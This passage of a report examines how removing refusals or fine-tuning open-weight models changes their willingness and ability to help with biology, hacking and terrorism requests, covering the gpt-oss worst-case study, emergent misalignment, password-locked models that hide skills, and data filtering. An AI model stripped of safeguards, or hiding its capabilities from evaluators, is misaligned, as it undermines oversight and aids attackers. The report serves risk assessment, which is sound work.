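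Fine-tuning the smallest Qwen model to comply actually reduced its compliance, from 74% in the version Alibaba published to 51%. Its accuracy also fell, from 51% to 45%, so its effective dangerous capability dropped from 0.38 to 0.23.

Some much stronger models also refuse little, at least in some fields. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering its Kimi K3 model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before that date, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the model's hacking skills. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software) or from attacking a simulated company network.

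With refusals out of the way, the scores reflect what K3 could do. The simulated attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its own choosing on the target. The best models managed it for 20 of the 41 on average. K3 was trying throughout, so it failed for lack of skill, and removing its refusals would probably have done little to change that. This is an inference, as UK AISI / CAISI did not test K3 with its refusals removed. The tests were also preliminary, and the simulated network had no defenders watching it.

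UK AISI / CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An attacker who can't get past them might get more help from K3, even though it is less capable at hacking. Multiplying accuracy by compliance accounts for this. A model that succeeds 40% of the time and never refuses is more useful to an attacker than one that would succeed 80% of the time but agrees to only one request in ten, because it completes 40% of requests rather than 8%.

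A model that is willing to hack may still refuse requests in other fields, so the effect of stripping has to be worked out for each subject. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, ran a pilot test of 27 models in July 2026. Overall, the models fully refused 57% of requests for help with terrorism. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those on subjects such as planning and avoiding detection. The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of all requests. For a typical model, stripping might therefore raise compliance by up to 80 percentage points on explosives but by only about 33 on planning. The pilot put each request to a model once and did not argue with refusals, so a persistent user would probably get more help from the original models, and stripping would add less than these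 figures suggest.

Even rare refusals can matter in a long project. If the original model refuses 5% of requests at random and an attack needs 20 requests, the chance of getting through without a refusal is 36%. A person can often reword a refused request and carry on, but a program that runs the model unattended may stop. A stripped variant could therefore be more useful to its user than one would expect from a 5% refusal rate.

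### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also make a model more willing without meaning to. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned copies of their models on conversations in which every answer was safe and many were refusals. They wanted to see what might happen when a well-meaning developer adapts a model for an ordinary purpose and then publishes it. Fine-tuning on the larger of two such datasets raised compliance with harmful biology requests from 3% to 77% in the largest Llama model and from 0% to 86% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Compliance rose only to 26% in the smallest Llama, and it fell in the smallest Qwen, which had rarely refused before.

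This kind of training did not make the models more knowledgeable. The largest Qwen model's accuracy on the computer-security questions fell from 63% to 54%, whereas deliberately removing its refusals had changed that score by at most one point. Someone who wanted the most dangerous version of the model would do better to remove its refusals deliberately.

Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, tested how consistent this effect is. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two widely used collections of everyday questions and answers, repeating each run five times and changing only the random numbers used in training. They then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions. The models complied with substantially more of them in every case, but the size of the increase varied. One version of the Llama model complied with 73% of the instructions after one run and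 82% after another. A researcher who trained the model only once could easily mistake a difference of this size for the effect of a new safeguard.

To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Its safeguards weakened far less, and after the first round of training on one of the collections, it complied slightly less often than the original. The damage therefore seems to come from new material, not simply from the training process. Fine-tuning didn't weaken the safeguards of every model. GPT-4o-mini, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, became less compliant with harmful requests. They suspect that OpenAI had added its own protections, either during the fine-tuning or when the model answered.

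### Harm that nobody requested

In all of these experiments, someone asked for something harmful and the model complied. A more worrying possibility is that modifying a model could make it do harm when nobody asks. The best-known evidence is an experiment, described by Fraser and colleagues, in which Jan Betley and others fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly in response to a range of questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley's team called emergent misalignment.

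A stripped model won't necessarily behave like this. Betley's model learned to produce harmful work, while a directly edited model only loses its tendency to refuse, and these changes may have very different side effects. The experiments with harmless fine-tuning don't show that stripped models behave this way either, because they measured how models respond to unsafe instructions. A model can be willing to answer any question about poisons and still give sound, friendly advice about cooking.

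Testing whether stripping has effects of its own requires a task that the original model never refuses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, used stock market predictions. He gave an original Gemma model and an original Qwen model the same background material on 60 Polish companies and asked whether each share would go up or down. He then put the same questions to a directly edited version of each model. The models made 21,600 decisions over 18 weeks of market data and never refused.

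The stripped models were more optimistic. The Gemma variant predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the Qwen variant 7.4 points more often. Both also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen, so the stripped models did not consistently become bolder.

The variants had not become better investors. The Polish market rose by about 15% during the period, and the optimistic Gemma variant did better than its original in weeks when prices rose and worse in weeks when they fell. A test that covered only rising weeks would have made it seem that removing refusals had made the model better at investing.

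Fafuła's paper is a draft by an independent researcher, and it covers only two pairs of models, with both variants made by the same person. He also had to discard one complete set of results because the Gemma variant came with an outdated file that garbled the instructions before they reached the model. He reran the test using the original's file. Anyone who compared the two downloads without checking would have mistaken this packaging fault for an effect of the changed weights. He found a change in judgement, with no sign of malice. That could still matter to someone who lets a stripped model make decisions unsupervised, since it may take risks that the original would have declined, on tasks that neither would refuse.

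## How much does training for a dangerous field add?

Removing refusals makes a model comply with more requests but leaves its knowledge roughly unchanged. Further training in biology or hacking could also give a variant skills that the original lacks. The most detailed public before-and-after comparison is the gpt-oss study, which OpenAI published in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained one variant of the larger gpt-oss model for biology and another for hacking. The biology variant improved substantially on many tests, but the hacking variant barely improved. OpenAI concluded that neither reached what it calls "High" capability.

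### The assumed attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch, and who had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Few people fit this description, and the researchers note that even assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice would have.

In one study, gpt-oss was given two kinds of training, anti-refusal training and domain training. Anti-refusal training brought the model's refusal rate close to 0% and left its score on a general science test intact. This refusal-stripped variant was included in all the later tests, and comparing it with the domain-trained model shows some of what the domain training added.

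The biology variant was trained to use a web browser and work through biology problems, and the same training run removed its refusals. The hacking variant was trained on a few hundred "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text.

Wallace and colleagues compared the variants with the original gpt-oss, OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They chose o3 because OpenAI had already judged it below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

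### Biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests, two on the stages of creating a biological threat and two on mistakes in laboratory procedures. The table combines the results with the expert baselines from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical summary published with the model.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Biology variant |
|---|---|---|---|
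| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things people learn from colleagues or by doing the work | 63% (a strong individual expert) and 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (the median expert) and 54% | Below both |
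| TroubleshootingBench | Find the mistake in a procedure that is not online | 36.4% (a strong individual expert) | Below |

A "strong individual expert" here means one who scored better than about 80% of the experts tested. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% figure for ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile score, while in OpenAI's model card it is the experts' consensus score. Either way, the variant scored below that figure and below the median expert.

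Biology training moved gpt-oss past an expert baseline only on the long-form questions, where the original had scored zero because it refused to answer. On every other test, the original was already on the same side of these baselines as the variant. Both versions beat the strong individual expert on tacit knowledge and failed the two tests of finding mistakes.

### Refusals, browsing and added skill

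Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology variant's improvement to the fact that it stopped refusing and could look things up, rather than to any gain in its skill at biology.

Refusals matter mainly for the long-form questions. The original model rarely refused questions on the other three tests, so removing refusals could not have raised those scores by much. On the long-form questions, a model could also do well without extra biology training. These questions covered several stages of creating a threat, and OpenAI reports that all the refusal-stripped versions of gpt-oss seemed able to put together information on every one of them.

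A user can connect a model to a web browser without changing its weights, and the original gpt-oss had already learned to use one. Someone who wants help with a laboratory procedure can therefore get part of the gain from browsing with the original, as long as it doesn't refuse the question. Training can also make a model better at searching, and only the variant has that improvement. OpenAI trained the model to browse and to answer biology questions in the same run, so the before-and-after scores cannot fully separate its improvement in searching from its improvement in biology.

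The gain credited to each change can also depend on the order in which the changes are made. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses every question on a test and scores 0%. It scores 25% without refusals, 32% with a browser as well, and 35% after biology training. Removing refusals then seems to add 25 points, browsing 7 and biology training 3. But if someone had added the browser first, the score would have stayed at 0%, and removing refusals would have seemed to add 32 points. Biology training adds the last 3 points in both cases.

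The best evidence on added skill comes from tests that ask the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Early experiments showed that gpt-oss trailed human experts most on this task, so OpenAI added training material for it. The variant still did not reach the expert baselines. Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most popular answer, but this didn't help. They did not expect dramatic changes from further training, because gpt-oss had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning before its release.

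### Comparison with other models

The biology variant did slightly worse than o3 overall. Wallace and colleagues report that it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and lost to it on the other tests. That lead is weak evidence of an advantage, because in OpenAI's model card o3 comes first on tacit knowledge too. The results probably differ because the paper used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one.

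The gpt-oss variant was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but often only by a little. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, its score was within the margin of error of the other three models, which OpenAI had jailbroken. TroubleshootingBench was the only one of the four tests on which it had a statistically significant lead over all three, and the original gpt-oss also had a significant lead on that test.

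OpenAI's tests with SecureBio had similar results. On average, the worst-case variants scored about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and had people probe them by hand. According to OpenAI, the variant was less reliable than o3 in this wider assessment and its answers had less depth.

### Why hacking improved so little

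To test hacking, OpenAI used professional-level capture-the-flag challenges that it had kept out of the training. It gave each model 12 tries at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any try succeeded. The hacking variant did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the error bars and may be due to chance. OpenAI reports that the variant scored 3 percentage points below o3.

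The harder test used five simulated computer networks, on which a model had to plan an attack and carry out several steps in a row. Every model, including the hacking variant and o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues say that models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", but OpenAI's model card says that no model solved any network even with them. OpenAI had no human baseline for hacking but expected that a security professional could break into all five networks and solve most of the challenges.

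Wallace and colleagues give three reasons why training helped so much less here than in biology:

- The original never refused the hacking tests, so the variant had nothing to gain from losing its refusals. (This is the same situation as Kimi K3's in the British and American government tests.)
- Browsing was of little use. The variant didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something that helped it make progress in only 4%.
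- Most failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. The models wasted time on slow commands, made errors with their tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks of this kind, and extra hacking practice did not fix these weaknesses.

OpenAI also tried training the model on examples of successful attacks and having it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that a few hundred tries per challenge would raise the success rate considerably, but repeating attempts requires no change to the weights.

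This amount of hacking training, on practice puzzles, did not turn a model that couldn't attack a simple network into one that could. Hacking training may still be useful, because the error bars are wide enough to include a real improvement of several points.

### Was the added risk really small?

In their August 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount to what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but would not advance the frontier much. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they went further and wrote that the "net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Test scores support this second claim less directly, because it is about what people will do with the model rather than its capabilities.

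The comparison with other open-weight models is flawed because OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training, but this flaw makes the conclusion safer. Suppose the trained gpt-oss scores 45% on some test and an untrained rival scores 42%. If the same training would have raised the rival to 44%, an attacker who chose gpt-oss would gain only 1 point, so the 3-point gap is an overestimate. Wallace and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. As a partial check, they tested a commercial research tool that appeared to be DeepSeek R1 with a browser added.

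The size of the gap also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI relies on them in its model card to argue that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same variant would have looked further ahead of its rivals. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider the total level of risk as well as the amount each release adds.

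A more serious problem is that the variants may not have been as dangerous as an attacker could make them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and left out important skills. The hacking practice, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the models only basic tools and did not try teaching gpt-oss the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training. The finding that the variants stayed below o3 therefore applies only to this team's attempt, although the team had the advantage of OpenAI's own training methods.

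The conclusion also covers only the effect of releasing gpt-oss, not what a variant adds for someone who already has the model. Even if gpt-oss added nothing beyond DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, a variant could still be far more useful than the released model on questions the released model refuses.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check its methods before the release. One of them, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its review in October 2025. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. According to METR, OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. METR's own table lists eight as adopted, including five of the six urgent ones, and METR considered the sixth partly addressed.

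(OpenAI's model card gives figures for all its outside reviewers together: 22 recommendations, of which it acted on 11. These included nine of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent.)

Some of the changes affected the results. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated how well models did, then retested all the models. OpenAI also added the training material on finding mistakes in procedures and reported more about refusals. METR had paid special attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. A variant that passed it might have been hard to describe as below "High".

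METR's main objection was that nobody outside OpenAI could tell what "High" required. OpenAI had not published which expert baselines a model would have to beat, or why it chose those baselines. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers how an attack might happen and what safeguards are available. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Readers can therefore check that the biology variant failed two tests, but not whether those failures were enough to keep it below "High".

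OpenAI also explained why it had turned down three urgent recommendations from its reviewers. One was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap, since it measured something the other tests did not. Another was to let every model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected it to add little.

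The third was to work out how well an attacker could do by using a closed model for most questions and an open-weight one for those the closed model refuses. OpenAI said this would reveal little, because closed models answered nearly all of its harmless test questions. That is true of the tests, but it also means they provide little evidence about attackers who ask openly harmful questions.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing gpt-oss was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison with an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

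METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or people who might make the model more dangerous by accident. Its example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for its own research and then publishes the weights. The start-up might have better data than any attacker, and its customers would get the retrained model without training anything themselves.

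### What higher scores mean in a laboratory

A model can answer questions about laboratory work better than most experts and still be of little use to a complete novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people, most of them undergraduates and all with little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

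The participants worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got a goal, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. To succeed at the core steps, a participant had to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This doesn't show that AI was a hindrance or that it was useless, because with so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

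Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

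The models' mistakes limited their usefulness. When participants were assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials, and beginners had no easy way to notice. People in the AI group requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial ran the models without safety classifiers, which are filters outside the weights, but did not test refusal-stripped or domain-trained variants. It is still relevant to gpt-oss, because o3 was one of the models participants could use and gpt-oss's biology variant was roughly as good as o3. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since more practised users with better tools could get more out of the same models.

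The trial suggests that a few extra points on a biology test would make little difference to a beginner. If access to several of the best models of mid-2025 multiplied a novice's chances by about 1.4, moving from a good model to a slightly better one probably helped much less. Going from a model that refuses to one that answers is a bigger step, closer to the difference between the two groups in the trial. But the original gpt-oss would probably have helped with many of these harmless tasks too. Its refusals would matter most when a question revealed what the person was trying to make.

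### Newer models

All of these results are for 2025 models. No developer appears to have published an equally detailed before-and-after study of a 2026 model, although some now recommend the practice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls testing a model after hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing its weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models.

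The closest recent comparison covers only released models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others on newer versions of the four SecureBio tests. On the questions about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and the lowest-scoring model scored 48.3%. More than half of the biologists who answered questions in their own specialities scored below 31%. The original gpt-oss was one of the 12 other models, so it also scored well above this expert baseline without any special training.

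Beam also answered nearly all of the advanced biology questions. It refused 4.9% of them, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. An attacker who needs help with such questions therefore has little reason to strip the refusals from any of these models or retrain them. But Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of openly harmful requests in Reflection AI's own tests, so a refusal-stripped Beam could be much more useful to an attacker than the original.

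Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The company compared the models' performance as released, an approach that Wallace and colleagues had criticised in earlier releases. The scores can't show how much Beam would improve if someone trained it for biology, or whether it would improve more than its rivals.

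The hacking results are the most out of date. In 2025, gpt-oss could not break into a simple simulated network, and its hacking training failed to help partly because it handled long tasks badly. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could complete a 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. A model that can already manage its time and tools might gain more from extra hacking practice than gpt-oss did, because more of its failures would come from weak hacking skills. But it might also have learned most of those skills before its release, in which case the gain would again be small.

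## Did the training reveal a skill or teach a new one?

How much a model like Kimi K3 would gain from extra hacking practice depends partly on the skills already in its weights. Training can bring out a skill that the model has but seldom shows, or add one it lacks. These cases lead to different conclusions about the variant.

If training only revealed a skill, the original model already had it. Anyone with the original's weights could bring the skill out with one training run, and withdrawing the variant would leave it in every copy of the original. A skill that training taught came from the trainer's material, and the original's developer never released it. Anyone who wants to keep such a skill scarce can guard that material as well as the variant's weights. The premise that everything a variant can do was latent in its original is therefore true only of revealed skills.

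### Models with a skill hidden on purpose

Evaluators usually can't look up which skills a model has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding skills themselves, so they knew the skills were there to be found. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance through further training, without using the password.

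Researchers often test whether a skill is latent by seeing how few examples it takes to bring it out. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter does and is harder to memorise.

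Needing many examples doesn't prove that a skill is new. In the multiple-choice result, the model already had the skill, but it still took hundreds of examples to bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained small models on a toy task, and those that had learned the locked behaviour from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it afterwards. Needing few examples doesn't prove that the model already had the skill either, because one example is enough to teach a single fact, such as a phone number. Evaluators can guard against this by testing the model on questions that were not in the training, as Greenblatt and colleagues did.

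The quality of the examples matters too. Training on examples from a weaker model raised the locked models above that model's level, but often left them well below what they could do with the password. An evaluator with only mediocre examples might therefore underestimate a hidden skill, and more examples of the same quality would not help. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3's weapons-related and hacking skills, because those tests used examples from an earlier version of Claude.

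If a skill appears after training on a different subject, that is better evidence that the model already had it. In the password experiments, training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. A few hundred mathematics problems are unlikely to teach a model to program, so if its programming recovers after training on them, it almost certainly had the skill already.

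Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which is useful when nobody can write good examples but somebody can recognise a right answer. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming, but did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at it. Reinforcement learning can reward only the right answers that a model produces, and this one produced too few. The mathematical skill was in the weights throughout, so a failure of reinforcement learning is poor evidence that a skill is missing.

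Real hidden skills may be harder to bring out than these. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained the strong behaviour specially, which may have made it unusually easy to recover, and a real skill might be hidden by something more complicated than a password check. They also define capability narrowly, counting a model as having a capability only if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt doesn't count if it supplies the capability, for example by including a French–English dictionary when the task is to translate French words. This definition excludes a skill that a little fine-tuning can bring out but no prompt can, although an attacker with the weights could still use it.

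### Giving the original many attempts

Evaluators can also look for a latent skill without training the model. They let the original model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If the original solves a problem this way, training that makes it succeed more often may not have taught it a new skill.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will succeed at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

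| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Training that raises a model's success rate from 2% to 50% can matter a great deal to the user, even if it only revealed a skill the model already had. With the original model, a person would need 35 attempts for an even chance of one success, and would have to recognise that success. Someone looking for flaws in a program on a private computer might run 35 attempts overnight and have software check each one. In a laboratory where each attempt takes two weeks, 35 attempts would take 16 months. On a live network, the defenders might notice the intruder long before the 35th attempt.

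Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss. The model's hacking scores were already based on 12 attempts at each challenge. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts, about 30 times as many, to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

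The estimate allows for the fact that a model which has failed once will often fail again in the same way. It comes from a curve that Wallace and colleagues fitted to their results:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here α describes how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, they are independent, as in the table. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, and a model with a 2% success rate per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once instead of 87%.

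This is weak evidence that gpt-oss has professional hacking skills hidden in its weights. The curve always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, which is correct only if gpt-oss could eventually solve every challenge. If 30% of the challenges were beyond its ability, it could not reach 75% in 367 attempts or any larger number. Wallace and colleagues describe the method as naive.

A model might score 2% on a test because it has a 2% chance of solving each question, or because it always solves 2 questions in 100 and never solves the rest. If one success in 100 attempts counted as solving a question, the score would rise to about 87% in the first case but stay at 2% in the second. Evaluators therefore have to run the repeated attempts, since they can't work out the result from the single-attempt score.

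Lucky guesses can also distort the test's results. Ten random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 94% of the time, so the test is useless for multiple-choice questions. It works best on tasks where a wrong method is unlikely to give a right result, such as writing a computer program that has to pass a series of checks.

### Can reinforcement learning add a new ability?

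OpenAI made its gpt-oss variants mainly by reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether this method can give a language model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the many-attempts test to compare models before and after reinforcement learning based on automatic checks. It tested them on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The starting model for mathematics was a pretrained model, while those for programming and images had already been through some post-training.

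The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models surpassed them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. Before the training, a 32-billion-parameter model could solve about 9% more of one set of mathematics problems within 128 attempts than it could afterward. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

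Yue and colleagues explain this by saying that the training makes a model concentrate on approaches that have earned rewards. The model uses those approaches more reliably but loses some of the variety that had occasionally solved other problems. The starting model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. In a check on two problems, the trained model's answers were ones that the starting model was already likely to produce.

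The researchers also checked whether the starting models were just guessing. One starting model gave at least one answer with correct reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved on a school mathematics test. On a harder competition test, five of six problems had such an answer, excluding one unclear case. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program written by lucky guessing would almost never pass all the checks.

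In the same study, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked answers from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, did better than its starting version however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that the smaller model learned ways of reasoning it had lacked. Such training doesn't always help, though. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on examples of successful attacks from a forerunner of o3 and found no improvement.

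Others have found that reinforcement learning can do more than reveal existing skills. ProRL (Liu and others, 2025) reported new abilities after longer training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that first finds the problems a model can't solve even in many attempts. A teacher then guides the model on problems near or beyond that limit, and reinforcement learning makes the new approaches reliable. Models from three families improved both on a single attempt and within 256 attempts. The new approaches could have come from the teacher, so this result contradicts Yue and colleagues less directly than it may seem to. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether much longer training would take a model past its starting version.

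Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts should count. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256. Suppose training then raised its success rate to 50%. A researcher who had stopped at 256 attempts would probably call this a new ability, but would almost certainly have seen the original model succeed if they had allowed 100,000. No number is correct in principle. Yue and colleagues point out that even choosing words at random would eventually produce the right answer, given an astronomical number of attempts. The sensible limit for judging a variant is the number of attempts a would-be misuser has the resources to make and check.

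That limit matters a lot when a task has several steps. Suppose a task has five steps and the original model gets each one right 2% of the time. If the user can't check anything until the end, the chance of completing the task is 0.02^5, or about 3 in a billion. After training that raises each step to 50%, the chance is about 3%. The original could sometimes do each step, but nobody could have got the whole task out of it by repetition. A user who could check each step before going on would need about 250 attempts on average with the original and 10 with the variant. The training therefore helps people most when they can't tell whether an intermediate step has worked.

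### Leaving the knowledge out

Many dangerous tasks depend on facts as well as reasoning, and a model is unlikely to guess a long series of obscure facts however many attempts it gets. If a developer keeps the relevant texts out of pretraining, anyone who wants a variant with that knowledge has to teach it to the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering the training data protects a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on an unfiltered collection of text and the others on the same collection after filters had removed documents that might relate to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The models were otherwise alike, so the unfiltered one served as a baseline for how the others would have performed without filtering.

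The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the excluded subjects. They did no better than chance on a version of the test that did not show the answer options side by side. Their general knowledge showed no sign of damage.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of material the filters had removed. They report that the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That is more than ten times as much training as models withstood when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

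Researchers also trained models on general text unrelated to biology. This quickly undid a method of suppressing knowledge after pretraining, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge. The result fits the idea that suppression only hides what a model has learned, while filtering keeps the model from learning it. General text could not have taught the models about biological threats, so the knowledge that came back must have been there already.

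O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands, so 10,000 steps is not a great obstacle in itself. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The fairly harmless questions and documents they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to create. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of undoing the safeguard at under $100 if the attacker already has suitable material. They treat the 10,000 steps as the most it takes to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present the same figure as how much training the models resisted.

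Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. A person who already has the right document can therefore get help with it from the original model, without a variant. But that person could also read the document, so the model adds less than if it had supplied the information itself. Some models resisted the supplied passages because they combined filtering with suppression after pretraining, but none withstood further training and a supplied passage together.

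The experiment used small models that got only half of the questions right on a standard biology test. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the full version of this multiple-choice test, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the options alone. They suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests.

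Filtering training data may be more effective at keeping knowledge out of larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that were capable in biology but not medicine, which served as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, some on text without medical documents and others on text with only the medical words and passages removed. Both methods worked better as the models grew. Removing words and passages left the largest model as weak at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents left it as weak as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing.

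### Why halving gpt-oss's biology data made no visible difference

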